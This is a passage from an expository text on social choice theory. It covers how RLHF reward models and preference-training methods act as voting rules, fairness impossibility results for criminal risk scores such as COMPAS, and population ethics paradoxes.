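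Annotators often disagree, but the reward model gives each answer only one score, so fitting it resolves their disagreements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which voting rule the fitting amounts to.

### From comparisons to rewards

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo had already proposed in 1929 for ranking players in tournaments. It assumes that each answer y to a given prompt has a score r(y), and that a randomly chosen person prefers y to z with probability

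σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance.

Each comparison contributes a *loss*, a penalty for predicting it badly, equal to log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the other's. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. Developers adjust the reward model to make the total loss as small as they can.

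They then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities. In theory, the best compromise multiplies the original probability of each answer y by e^(β·r(y)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β pushes the model harder towards high rewards. A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), is designed to reach the same result without a separate reward model.

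The Bradley–Terry formula treats disagreement among annotators as noise, as if they all shared one scale and sometimes misread it. This assumption is plausible when they judge which of two summaries is more accurate, but much less so when they judge answers about abortion, where two annotators may disagree because each is correctly applying different standards.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

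The Borda rule ranks options by the average rate at which each beats the others. Suppose developers know, for every pair of answers y and z, the exact share P(y, z) of people who prefer y to z, and can give each answer any score.

At the best fit, a tiny change in r(y) leaves the total loss unchanged. Its effect on the loss from comparing y with z is proportional to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted share minus the actual one. These differences must therefore cancel out over all of y's rivals:

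sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum of P(y, z).

The right-hand side is y's average win rate times the number of rivals. Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if y had tied with itself, turns the left-hand side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the answers, including y. This function is the same for every answer and rises with t, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

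Versions of this result go back to Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved it for training on human feedback. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and 40% rank them as B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
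| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority puts A first. With C's score fixed at 0, solving the equations gives B 1.55 and A 1.24. The fitted model therefore predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do, and that 82% prefer B to C, when everybody does. The two errors cancel in B's average win rate.

Training can magnify this small lead. If the language model gives each answer a third of the time before training, it will give B 51% of the time and A 38% after training with β = 1. With β = 10, which corresponds to the default setting in the original DPO paper, it will give B about 95% of the time.

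Without C, A would have won by 60% to 40%. The Borda rule therefore violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but that alone doesn't make B the wrong answer. B is nobody's last choice, while 40% of people rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the rule favours widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, and its critics complain that this rewards blandness.

### Paraphrases as extra candidates

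C's effect is harder to defend if C is only a clumsier paraphrase of B. Everyone then ranks C just below B, so adding C gives B a unanimous win that A doesn't get. If C had been a clumsy paraphrase of A instead, A's average would have been 0.8 and B's 0.4.

Near-identical options are rare in elections but common among language model outputs. Developers usually get the answers for comparison by sampling from a model, which may express one idea in many ways and another in only a few. The number of paraphrases then affects the rewards, even though it depends more on the sampling than on anyone's preferences.

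Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. They proved that adding a near-duplicate then hardly changes the rewards, provided that people's choices change only gradually with the wording. That condition fails in the example, where everybody prefers B to its paraphrase. Someone also has to choose how to measure the distance between answers, and two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" shouldn't count as nearly the same.

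### Engineering choices that change the winner

Many developers ask several people to compare each pair of answers and keep only the majority's verdict, treating the minority's as noise. In the example, the data then show A beating B, A beating C and B beating C, as if everyone agreed. The reward model will rank the answers by how many of these contests they win, which is *Copeland's rule*. A comes first, though a different answer would have won if the developer had kept the minority's verdicts.

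*Nash learning from human feedback* uses no scores. Developers train a model against versions of itself, and a version wins a round if people would prefer its answer. They aim for a set of probabilities over answers that no other set would beat more than half the time. Without the penalty for moving away from the original model, that set is what social choice theorists call a *maximal lottery*. An answer that beats every rival head to head gets all the probability, so A wins here too.

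When majority preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery randomizes among the answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda rule puts C first, while two other well-known rules put A and B first, respectively. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11, because each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. An opponent who always answered A would gain nothing on average against this lottery. The opponent would face B seven times in eleven and win by 1 vote, and would face C once in eleven and lose by 7, so the gains and losses cancel.

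A model trained this way may give different people different answers to the same question. Conitzer and colleagues see a case for this on controversial subjects, since any single answer will leave out something that matters to one side. But each user gets only one answer and may not know there were others.

### What comparisons leave out

None of these rules accounts for how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college, using feedback from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for poorer students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by 20 units for each of the others. Including it raises average utility by 3.2, but answers that include it lose 80% of the comparisons,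 so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always work out which answer has the higher average utility. Arrow's critics raised the same difficulty about rankings, but it is not automatically a reason to give more weight to people who feel more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a chatbot that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

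The same information is lost when annotators follow different instructions. In one public dataset, half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model fitted to the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, one fitted to the harmlessness data 4%, and one fitted to both 25%. They then fitted a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. The rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The gain came from detecting the conflict in the data and from the researchers' own decision to be cautious.

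Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measured how much average utility a rule can lose. A rule's *distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst case consistent with the data. They assume everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses one answer over another with probability σ(η·d), where d is how much more utility the first answer gives them. The larger η is, the more reliably people choose the answer with higher utility, even when the difference is small.

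For large η, the answer with the highest Borda score has a distortion of at least about η, while a maximal lottery has a distortion of at most about η/2. No rule that uses a single comparison from each person can do better than η/2 in the worst case. If η were 20, people would choose the better of two answers 88% of the time when the difference was only 0.1, so the size of a majority would be little indication of how much its members care. The best guarantee would then be roughly a tenth of the achievable average.

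This is an argument for Nash learning, but it assumes that average utility is what matters, and that one person's scale from 0 to 1 is comparable with another's. The score sheet for the three friends' holiday made the second assumption too. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying the utilities instead of adding them favours the first. With one comparison per person, developers cannot tell a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split with strong preferences on both sides. Under some conditions two comparisons per person are enough, so the number of comparisons a company asks each person to make can determine which ideas of fairness it can act on.

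### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

The Borda result assumes that every answer can have any score. A real reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates each score from the answer's features. In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that if the score is a weighted sum of these features, the best fit can violate the Pareto condition, which the Borda rule satisfies.

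*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens. Its explanation is easier to follow with two invented features, detail and friendliness. Suppose 60% of annotators value both equally, while 40% dislike detail and don't care about friendliness.

| | Detail | Friendliness | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Reward (roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
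| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Near-copy of C | 0.99 | 1.02 | 2.01 | −0.99 | 0.99 |

The two groups rank A, B and C in opposite orders. Because every pair splits 60–40, the best fit spaces the three scores evenly, and the only weighted sum that does so ignores friendliness. We then add copies of A and B, and the near-copy of C in the last row. Everyone prefers the near-copy to C, but the two are so alike that this comparison barely affects the total loss. The weights therefore hardly change, and the near-copy gets a lower reward than C.

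*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the theorem for Bradley–Terry and a wide class of similar losses. Training with these losses also fails *majority consistency*, because the reward model may rank the options differently from the head-to-head majorities even when those majorities form a consistent ranking that the model could express.

Hollender and Kraiczy think the Pareto failure matters more when the voters are a short list of principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, than when they are a large group of annotators, who rarely agree unanimously. If developers train on such a list, an answer that is worse by every principle could receive the higher reward.

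They also show that the Pareto condition can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Three voters and two features are enough to produce a failure, although the number of answers in the examples grows with the size of the model. Because the proofs rely on carefully placed answers, they show that the condition is not guaranteed to hold, but not that failures are common.

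If the data are changed so that the differences between the compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, a weighted-sum reward does satisfy the Pareto condition, as long as at least two voters value different things. It still fails majority consistency, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this property is desirable here. With two kinds of voter, majority consistency would require the reward to follow the first kind completely if they were 51% of voters and the second kind completely if the first were 49%, even though many people would want a compromise.

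In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often the failures occur in real data and tried to enforce the conditions. They used rankings from an experiment in which each member of a five-person group ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic under discussion. A weighted-sum reward fitted by Bradley–Terry reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences.

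Their own method lets each answer's score depart from the weighted sum by a separate correction. It looks for weights that need small corrections and break few preferences, then keeps the weights and discards the corrections, which are no use for new answers. This reduced the reversals to 0.4% and 1.7%. The improvement is large, but they counted reversals among the same preferences they had used to choose the weights, so it doesn't show how well the weights would do on new answers. Where majorities formed circles, the method also had to drop some majority preferences before it could satisfy the rest.

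### One more annotator

Other conditions concern what happens when one annotator changes her mind or joins the group. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) treat a training method as a rule that turns a model's original probabilities and a set of rankings into new probabilities. They prove the following results and check them by computer.

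| | Moving an answer up a ranking never lowers its probability | Adding someone who ranks it first never lowers its probability | The order of two batches of data makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash learning | Only with a strong penalty | No | No |
| Proportional Borda | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nash learning penalizes the trained model for moving away from the original model. If annotators rank all the answers without ties, the method meets the first condition only when the penalty's strength is at least 0.125. The researchers who introduced the method tried values between 0.005 and 0.02.

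Holliday and colleagues tested this on 1,399 sets of rankings that OpenAI had collected, each with about 17 annotators ranking four answers, and used the starting probabilities of real language models. In one case under DPO, adding a person who ranked an answer first cut its probability from 87% to 27%, though that person's ranking of the other answers also affected the scores. Among the sets in which one person's ranking could shift a probability by at least one percentage point, 14–20% contained a violation of this kind at DPO's default setting.

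Those figures depend on starting models that were often almost certain of one answer. When all four answers started out equally likely, the violations under DPO were negligible, though Nash learning still produced large ones. The order of the data also affected Nash learning. In at least 18–21% of all the sets, the annotators could be split into two groups so that the probabilities differed noticeably depending on which group the model was trained on first.

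Some people have defended Nash learning with a theorem that derives maximal lotteries from a list of axioms. Holliday and colleagues reply that those axioms are not clearly more compelling than the condition in the first column, which maximal lotteries violate, but they do not conclude that developers should abandon the method. Proportional Borda multiplies each answer's original probability by an amount that grows with its Borda score. It meets all three conditions in the table, and developers could use it after a small change to an existing loss. But it keeps the Borda rule's sensitivity to paraphrases and lacks the maximal lottery's guarantee about average utility.

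### Choosing the rule on purpose

Social choice theory has at least revealed a hidden decision about how to aggregate preferences. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that machine learning systems often aggregate preferences "without explicit normative scrutiny". After the Borda result, a company can no longer say that its reward model simply reflects what people prefer. The theory also settles a few questions in the sense used here, since hardly anyone would defend a reward that contradicts a unanimous preference merely because of how the features happened to be arranged.

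Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers choose the voting rule openly. In one version, a jury ranks the possible answers to each prompt, a voting rule that the developers picked in advance combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and developers then simulate a representative population and combine its ratings.

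Under the plan, someone still has to decide who sits on the jury, whether experienced annotators should count for more, and how to combine their scores. The last choice matters partly because people may exaggerate. Suppose one annotator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the developers take the average, she can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If they take the median, the result is 6 whatever she reports, even if she sincerely thinks the answer is terrible.

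No theorem in this literature determines whether A or B should have won in the example with 60% and 40%. Someone who wants a chatbot to avoid offending people has a reason to prefer the Borda rule, and someone who thinks majorities should prevail has a reason to prefer Copeland's. They could have had the same disagreement about A and B directly. But a company has to choose one procedure for millions of prompts, most of which nobody has seen yet, so it is more like voters choosing a rule before the ballots are in.

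Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues object to using preferences as the input. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that preferences fail to capture the content of people's values, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They want AI systems to meet standards that suit their social roles, such as assistant, and they want the people affected to negotiate those standards. The objection applies even when annotators agree. An annotator who picks the gentler of two replies to a grieving user hasn't said whether she found it kinder, more honest or only shorter, and a reward model could learn to reward any of these qualities from her choice.

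But changing the input doesn't remove the need to combine it. People who negotiate standards will need a way to settle disagreements, and two standards that everyone accepts can still conflict over a particular answer. If answers rank A, B, C on helpfulness and B, C, A on harmlessness, someone has to decide how much each standard should count and whether C should affect the result.

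## Risk scores in criminal justice: three measures of fairness that cannot all hold

When two standards for a chatbot's answers conflict, a developer can at least look for an answer that meets both. Many American courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. People have proposed several standards for whether these scores treat racial groups fairly, but there is a proof that no score can meet them all, except in a few special situations.

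### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial tool developed by Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire about past arrests, friends and family, work, housing and drug use. The questionnaire has no question about race. In May 2016 the investigative news organization ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones.

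ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched risk scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, with criminal records. It checked whether 7,214 people scored before trial were arrested again within two years. It treated any score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
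|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, rated medium or high | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, rated low | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Share of those rated medium or high who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe based its defence on the last row, which shows that a medium or high rating was right about equally often for both groups, and slightly more often for Black defendants. Anthony Flores and colleagues also checked each score separately and found that defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups. ProPublica replied that this was the point of view of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that things look very different to defendants, especially those the tool wrongly classifies as future criminals.

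*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists had built their dataset. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affects the last row of the table but barely changes the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### One line of algebra

The two sides were using different measures. Call a person *flagged* if the tool predicts that he will reoffend.

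- *Calibration*: among people with the same score, the same share reoffend in each group. The version for a yes-or-no prediction is *equal predictive value*: among people the tool flags, the same share reoffend in each group.
- *Equal false positive rates*: among people who don't reoffend, the tool flags the same share in each group.
- *Equal false negative rates*: among people who do reoffend, the tool fails to flag the same share in each group.

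Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these quantities constrain one another. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. This share is the group's *base rate*. If FNR is the false negative rate, the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN people. If PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, then for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

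FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35 in each of two groups of 600 people, and the groups differ only in their base rates.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Reoffend, and the tool flags them | 195 | 156 |
| All those the tool flags | 325 | 260 |
| Flagged, but don't reoffend | 130 | 104 |
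| Don't reoffend | 300 | 360 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The designer could bring the first group's false positive rate down to 29%, but only by giving up one of the other equalities. To keep flags right 60% of the time, the tool would have to miss 57% of the first group's reoffenders instead of 35%. If it still missed 35%, flags would be right 69% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

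In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with equal predictive value for both groups could not also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Some critics had objected that ProPublica set its cutoff too low, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance in error rates at a higher cutoff too. The base rates count arrests, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap reflects policing, and a score calibrated for arrests may not be calibrated for crimes.

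Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores expressed as probabilities, with no cutoff. Their version of calibration requires that, in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. They also require the two groups to have the same average score among reoffenders and, separately, among non-reoffenders.

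A short argument shows why these conditions conflict. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of non-reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, which rearranges to

p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x.

If two groups have the same x and y but different base rates, both can satisfy this equation only if x = 0 and y = 1. Every reoffender then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. The only other exception is equal base rates. Giving everyone the base rate as a score then meets all three conditions, although such a score is no use to a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

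The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a judge's own estimates would not avoid the conflict. It also settles part of the COMPAS dispute, because it shows that both sides could be right about their figures and that no better tool would have satisfied them both. As with Arrow's theorem, people still have to decide which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one.

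### Weighing the two errors

One approach is to compare the harm that each error does. Suppose that releasing someone who reoffends is k times as bad as detaining someone who would not have reoffended. If a defendant's risk is r, detaining him does more good than harm when r × k is greater than 1 − r, or when r is above 1/(1 + k). Chouldechova cites estimates of k from 2.6 to upwards of 15. If k is 2.6, a judge should detain anyone whose risk is above about 28%, and if k is 15, anyone above about 6%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on k, which is partly a value judgement about how many people it is acceptable to lock up needlessly to prevent one crime.

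This reasoning gives one threshold for everybody, whatever the number is. Sharad Goel, who studies fairness in algorithms, defends a similar view in the abstract of a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. He argues that it is often best to treat similarly risky people alike, and that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is supposed to protect. For example, if a court released riskier Black defendants to equalize the rates, their neighbours, many of them also Black, might suffer more crime.

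But a single threshold doesn't account for who bears the mistakes. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged people a longer sentence. If the sentence were a year longer, then at the Broward error rates, among defendants who were not going to reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. Someone who thinks the courts shouldn't add to the burdens of a group that already has more than its share will want to count this difference separately, which the cost formula doesn't do.

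### Coins in two rooms

A second response is that some of the measures have nothing to do with fairness, so violating them is no loss. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues for this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* with an imaginary case. Each person gets a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then assigned at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

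| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 coins at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 coins at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 10 in 20 | 10 in 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
| Predictive value | 3 in 4 | 3 in 5 |

The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are close to even. Nobody could predict better, and it is hard to see how the predictor is unfair to anyone for being in room B. Yet both error rates differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness, although unequal ones may be evidence that something else is wrong. The predictor also violates equal predictive value, Northpointe's own measure, so that isn't necessary either. Of the eleven measures Hedden considers, only calibration is not ruled out as a requirement.

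Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a coin's label is a fact about that coin, which we could discover by tossing it many times. Nobody can release a defendant repeatedly to see what he does, so COMPAS has to rely on what other people with similar records did. Viganò and colleagues think that judging someone this way goes against his right to be treated as an individual, and may therefore be fair only under further conditions, such as equal error rates.

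Hedden partly anticipated this. He imagines sorting real people into the two rooms at random and giving each person a score for their risk of reoffending instead of a coin. The error rates can still differ without any unfairness to the people in one room. But he assumes that each score is the person's true probability, and data about other people can't establish that. So Viganò and colleagues are right that the coin case doesn't decide what fairness requires of COMPAS. They still need a reason to think that equal error rates would make up for the wrong they describe. If a court detains a man because of what other people did, it doesn't treat him any more as an individual by making the same mistake equally often with people of another race.

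Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the usual defense of calibration, that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whatever group a person belongs to. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score may be calibrated for Black and white defendants but not for men and women. In ProPublica's figures, 61% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 48% of the women. If a Black woman has a high score, the judge can't tell from calibration by race which rate applies to her. Requiring calibration for every group wouldn't fix this, because the people about whom the tool is wrong also form a group, so only a perfect predictor could meet the requirement. Someone therefore has to choose the groups for which calibration matters. There are good moral reasons to choose race, but Hu argues that the choice doesn't follow from what a score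 means.

Other critics would relax calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we don't consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that there is no reason to be stricter with algorithms. It allows for adjusting predictions afterwards to reduce a gap in false positive rates. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition that every calibrated score meets and that is compatible with equal error rates even in nontrivial cases. As with Maskin's weaker form of independence, this resolves the conflict only for people who agree that the weaker condition captures what they cared about.

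### Changing what follows from a score

Hedden also argues that when a fair prediction leads to an unjust result, the best remedy may be to change something other than the prediction. He compares risk scores to congestion charges, which reduce traffic but burden poorer drivers more. A city could complicate the charge with exemptions, or keep it simple and cut taxes for people on low incomes. Similarly, a government could leave the score alone and reform the criminal justice system, pay reparations, or use different risk thresholds for different groups. The drawback of different thresholds is that two people with the same score would be treated differently because of their race, which is what made miscalibration seem unfair.

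The harm of a false positive also depends on how the score is used. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. Someone wrongly flagged then gets support he didn't need, which is much less serious than a longer sentence. If flagged people go to jail, a tool that wrongly flags every race at the same rate can still put many people at risk of needless detention. Across all groups in the Broward data, COMPAS gave medium or high ratings to 32% of the people who did not reoffend.

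### Warnings in Wisconsin, cutpoints in Washington

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* in July 2016, two months after ProPublica's report. Loomis argued that using the tool to sentence him violated his right to due process, partly because Northpointe keeps the formula secret. The court cited ProPublica's findings, noted that Northpointe disputed them, and allowed judges to keep using the scores within limits. Judges cannot use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and any report containing a score must include written warnings. One warning is that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.

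The court did not choose between the measures of fairness and said it was in no position to judge the research, so its warning leaves the choice to each sentencing judge. A judge who uses a Black defendant's score without discounting it accepts the unequal error rates. If she discounts it, she no longer treats equal scores equally, and the warning doesn't specify how large the discount should be.

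The federal prison system uses a different tool, PATTERN, which Congress requires the Justice Department to review every year. Prisoners in the two lower risk categories can earn 15 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days in approved programmes, while those in the two higher categories can earn 10. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. It found that PATTERN predicts reoffending well overall but overstates the risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people. For example, Black and white women had almost the same average score on the general scale at their last assessment, but 27% of the Black women and 34% of the white women reoffended within three years.

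This is a failure of calibration, the measure on which COMPAS did well. The impossibility theorems don't make this failure unavoidable, because a designer can still satisfy calibration alone. The attorney general had already moved the boundaries between the risk categories in 2022, which reduced the tool's racial impact without changing how it scores people. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to count new convictions instead of new arrests. The National Institute of Justice thinks this might remove some of the racial difference in the predictions, but it did not know when the data would be ready. The switch would also change each group's base rate, and so how far the three measures conflict.

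## Population ethics: impossible lists of conditions, and averaging over the theories that remain

Decisions about how far to let the climate warm or how much to spend on preventing human extinction partly determine who will ever live, whereas the defendants a court scores for risk exist whatever the judge decides. Population ethics deals with decisions of the first kind, and in particular with how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people live.

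On the *total view*, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of lifetime welfare. On the *average view*, it is the one with the highest welfare per person. The two agree whenever the number of people is fixed. Harsanyi's theorem can't be used to choose between them, because it applies only to a fixed group of people.

### From 1 million excellent lives to 100 million poor ones

Suppose a life at welfare 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and a life at 100 is excellent.

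| | Who lives | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ is better than A for everyone in A, and it adds 99 million people whose lives are worth living, so it seems at least as good as A. Z has the same number of people as A+, but they are all equally well off, and both total and average welfare are higher, so Z seems better than A+. By transitivity, Z is better than A, even though lives in Z are barely worth living.

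The philosopher Derek Parfit published a version of this argument in 1984. He used the name *repugnant conclusion* for the general claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The total view implies this directly, because enough small amounts add up to more than any large amount. But the argument from A to Z also troubles people who reject the total view, since they may accept each step for other reasons.

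The average view avoids the conclusion by ranking A first, but it has a worse problem. Suppose someone must add to A either 1 million people at welfare 50 or 100,000 people at −100, whose lives are torture. The first group lowers the average to 75 and the second only to about 82, so the average view ranks adding the tortured people as better.

### Arrhenius's five conditions

In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proved that no ranking of populations meets all of the following conditions.

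- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- *Non-extreme priority*: making one person slightly worse off can be justified if it raises enough other people from barely good lives to excellent ones.
- *Non-elitism*: making one of the best-off people slightly worse off can be justified if it raises enough worse-off people to her new level.
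- *Weak non-sadism*: there is some number of people with some level of suffering such that adding them is no better than adding any number of people whose lives are worth living.
- *Weak quality addition*: whatever population already exists, one can find a group with excellent lives and a group in terrible suffering such that adding the first is at least as good as adding the second along with any number of barely good lives.

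The proof uses five populations. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are the three lowest levels of welfare above zero. Each population below is at least as good as the one in the row above it.

| | Who lives | Condition used |
|---|---|---|
| P | A huge number of people at level 3 | – |
| Q | Some excellent lives and a few at level 3 | Quality addition and priority |
| R | More excellent lives and some terrible ones | Priority |
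| S | The same excellent lives and a huge number at level 1 | Non-sadism |
| T | As many people as in P, all at level 1 or 2 | Non-elitism |

By transitivity, T is at least as good as P. But everyone in P is better off than everyone in T, so egalitarian dominance makes P better than T.

Comparing different people's welfare offers a way out of Arrow's theorem but not Arrhenius's. Arrhenius points out that his theorem already assumes such comparisons and would hold even if we had all the information about people's welfare that we could want.

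The conditions are plausible, but not everyone accepts them. Simon Knutsson thinks it immoral to make some people's good lives better if that means someone else suffers, which the priority condition sometimes allows, so he calls Arrhenius's theorems "non-issues" for views like his. The proof also assumes that a finite number of small steps connects any two levels of welfare. Someone who thinks that no number of small losses could turn an excellent life into a mediocre one would reject that assumption, though it is hard to say where the large drop between the two would come.

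### What each way out costs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists eight ways of dealing with that conclusion. According to *Population axiology* (Greaves 2017), choosing a theory in this field appears to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

A few philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept the repugnant conclusion. Those who accept it because they hold the total view must also accept what Arrhenius calls the *very* repugnant conclusion. Suppose a population has 1 million people at −100, who suffer horribly, and 201 million people at 1. Its total is 101 million, so on the total view it is better than A.

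Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested giving up transitivity. Then A+ can be at least as good as A, Z better than A+, and A better than Z, without contradiction. But someone who can choose any of the three doesn't learn from this which to choose. Arrhenius has also restated his theorem in terms of what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity, and the result is a situation in which every available action is forbidden.

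Others leave some populations unranked. Parfit later tried to avoid the conclusion by appealing to imprecise comparisons, a proposal that *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* discusses. Leaving a single comparison open isn't enough, because anyone who accepts that A is better than Z and that Z is better than A+ must also accept that A is better than A+. The most natural remedy is to leave A unranked against both A+ and Z. This avoids saying that Z is better than A, but it also gives up the claim that A is better than Z, which was the intuition people wanted to protect. It doesn't escape Arrhenius's theorem either, because the theorem doesn't assume that every pair of populations can be ranked.

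The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, along with John Broome, have defended subtracting a *critical level* from each person's welfare before adding up the results. With a critical level of 5, A scores 1 million × 95 = 95 million, and Z scores 100 million × (−2) = −200 million, so A is better. But adding 100 people at welfare 4 makes the outcome worse by 100, while adding one person at −50 makes it worse by only 55. On this view, it would be better to create one person in agony than 100 people whose lives are worth living. And 100 million people at welfare 6 would still score higher than A, at 100 million to 95 million.

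### Twenty-nine signatures

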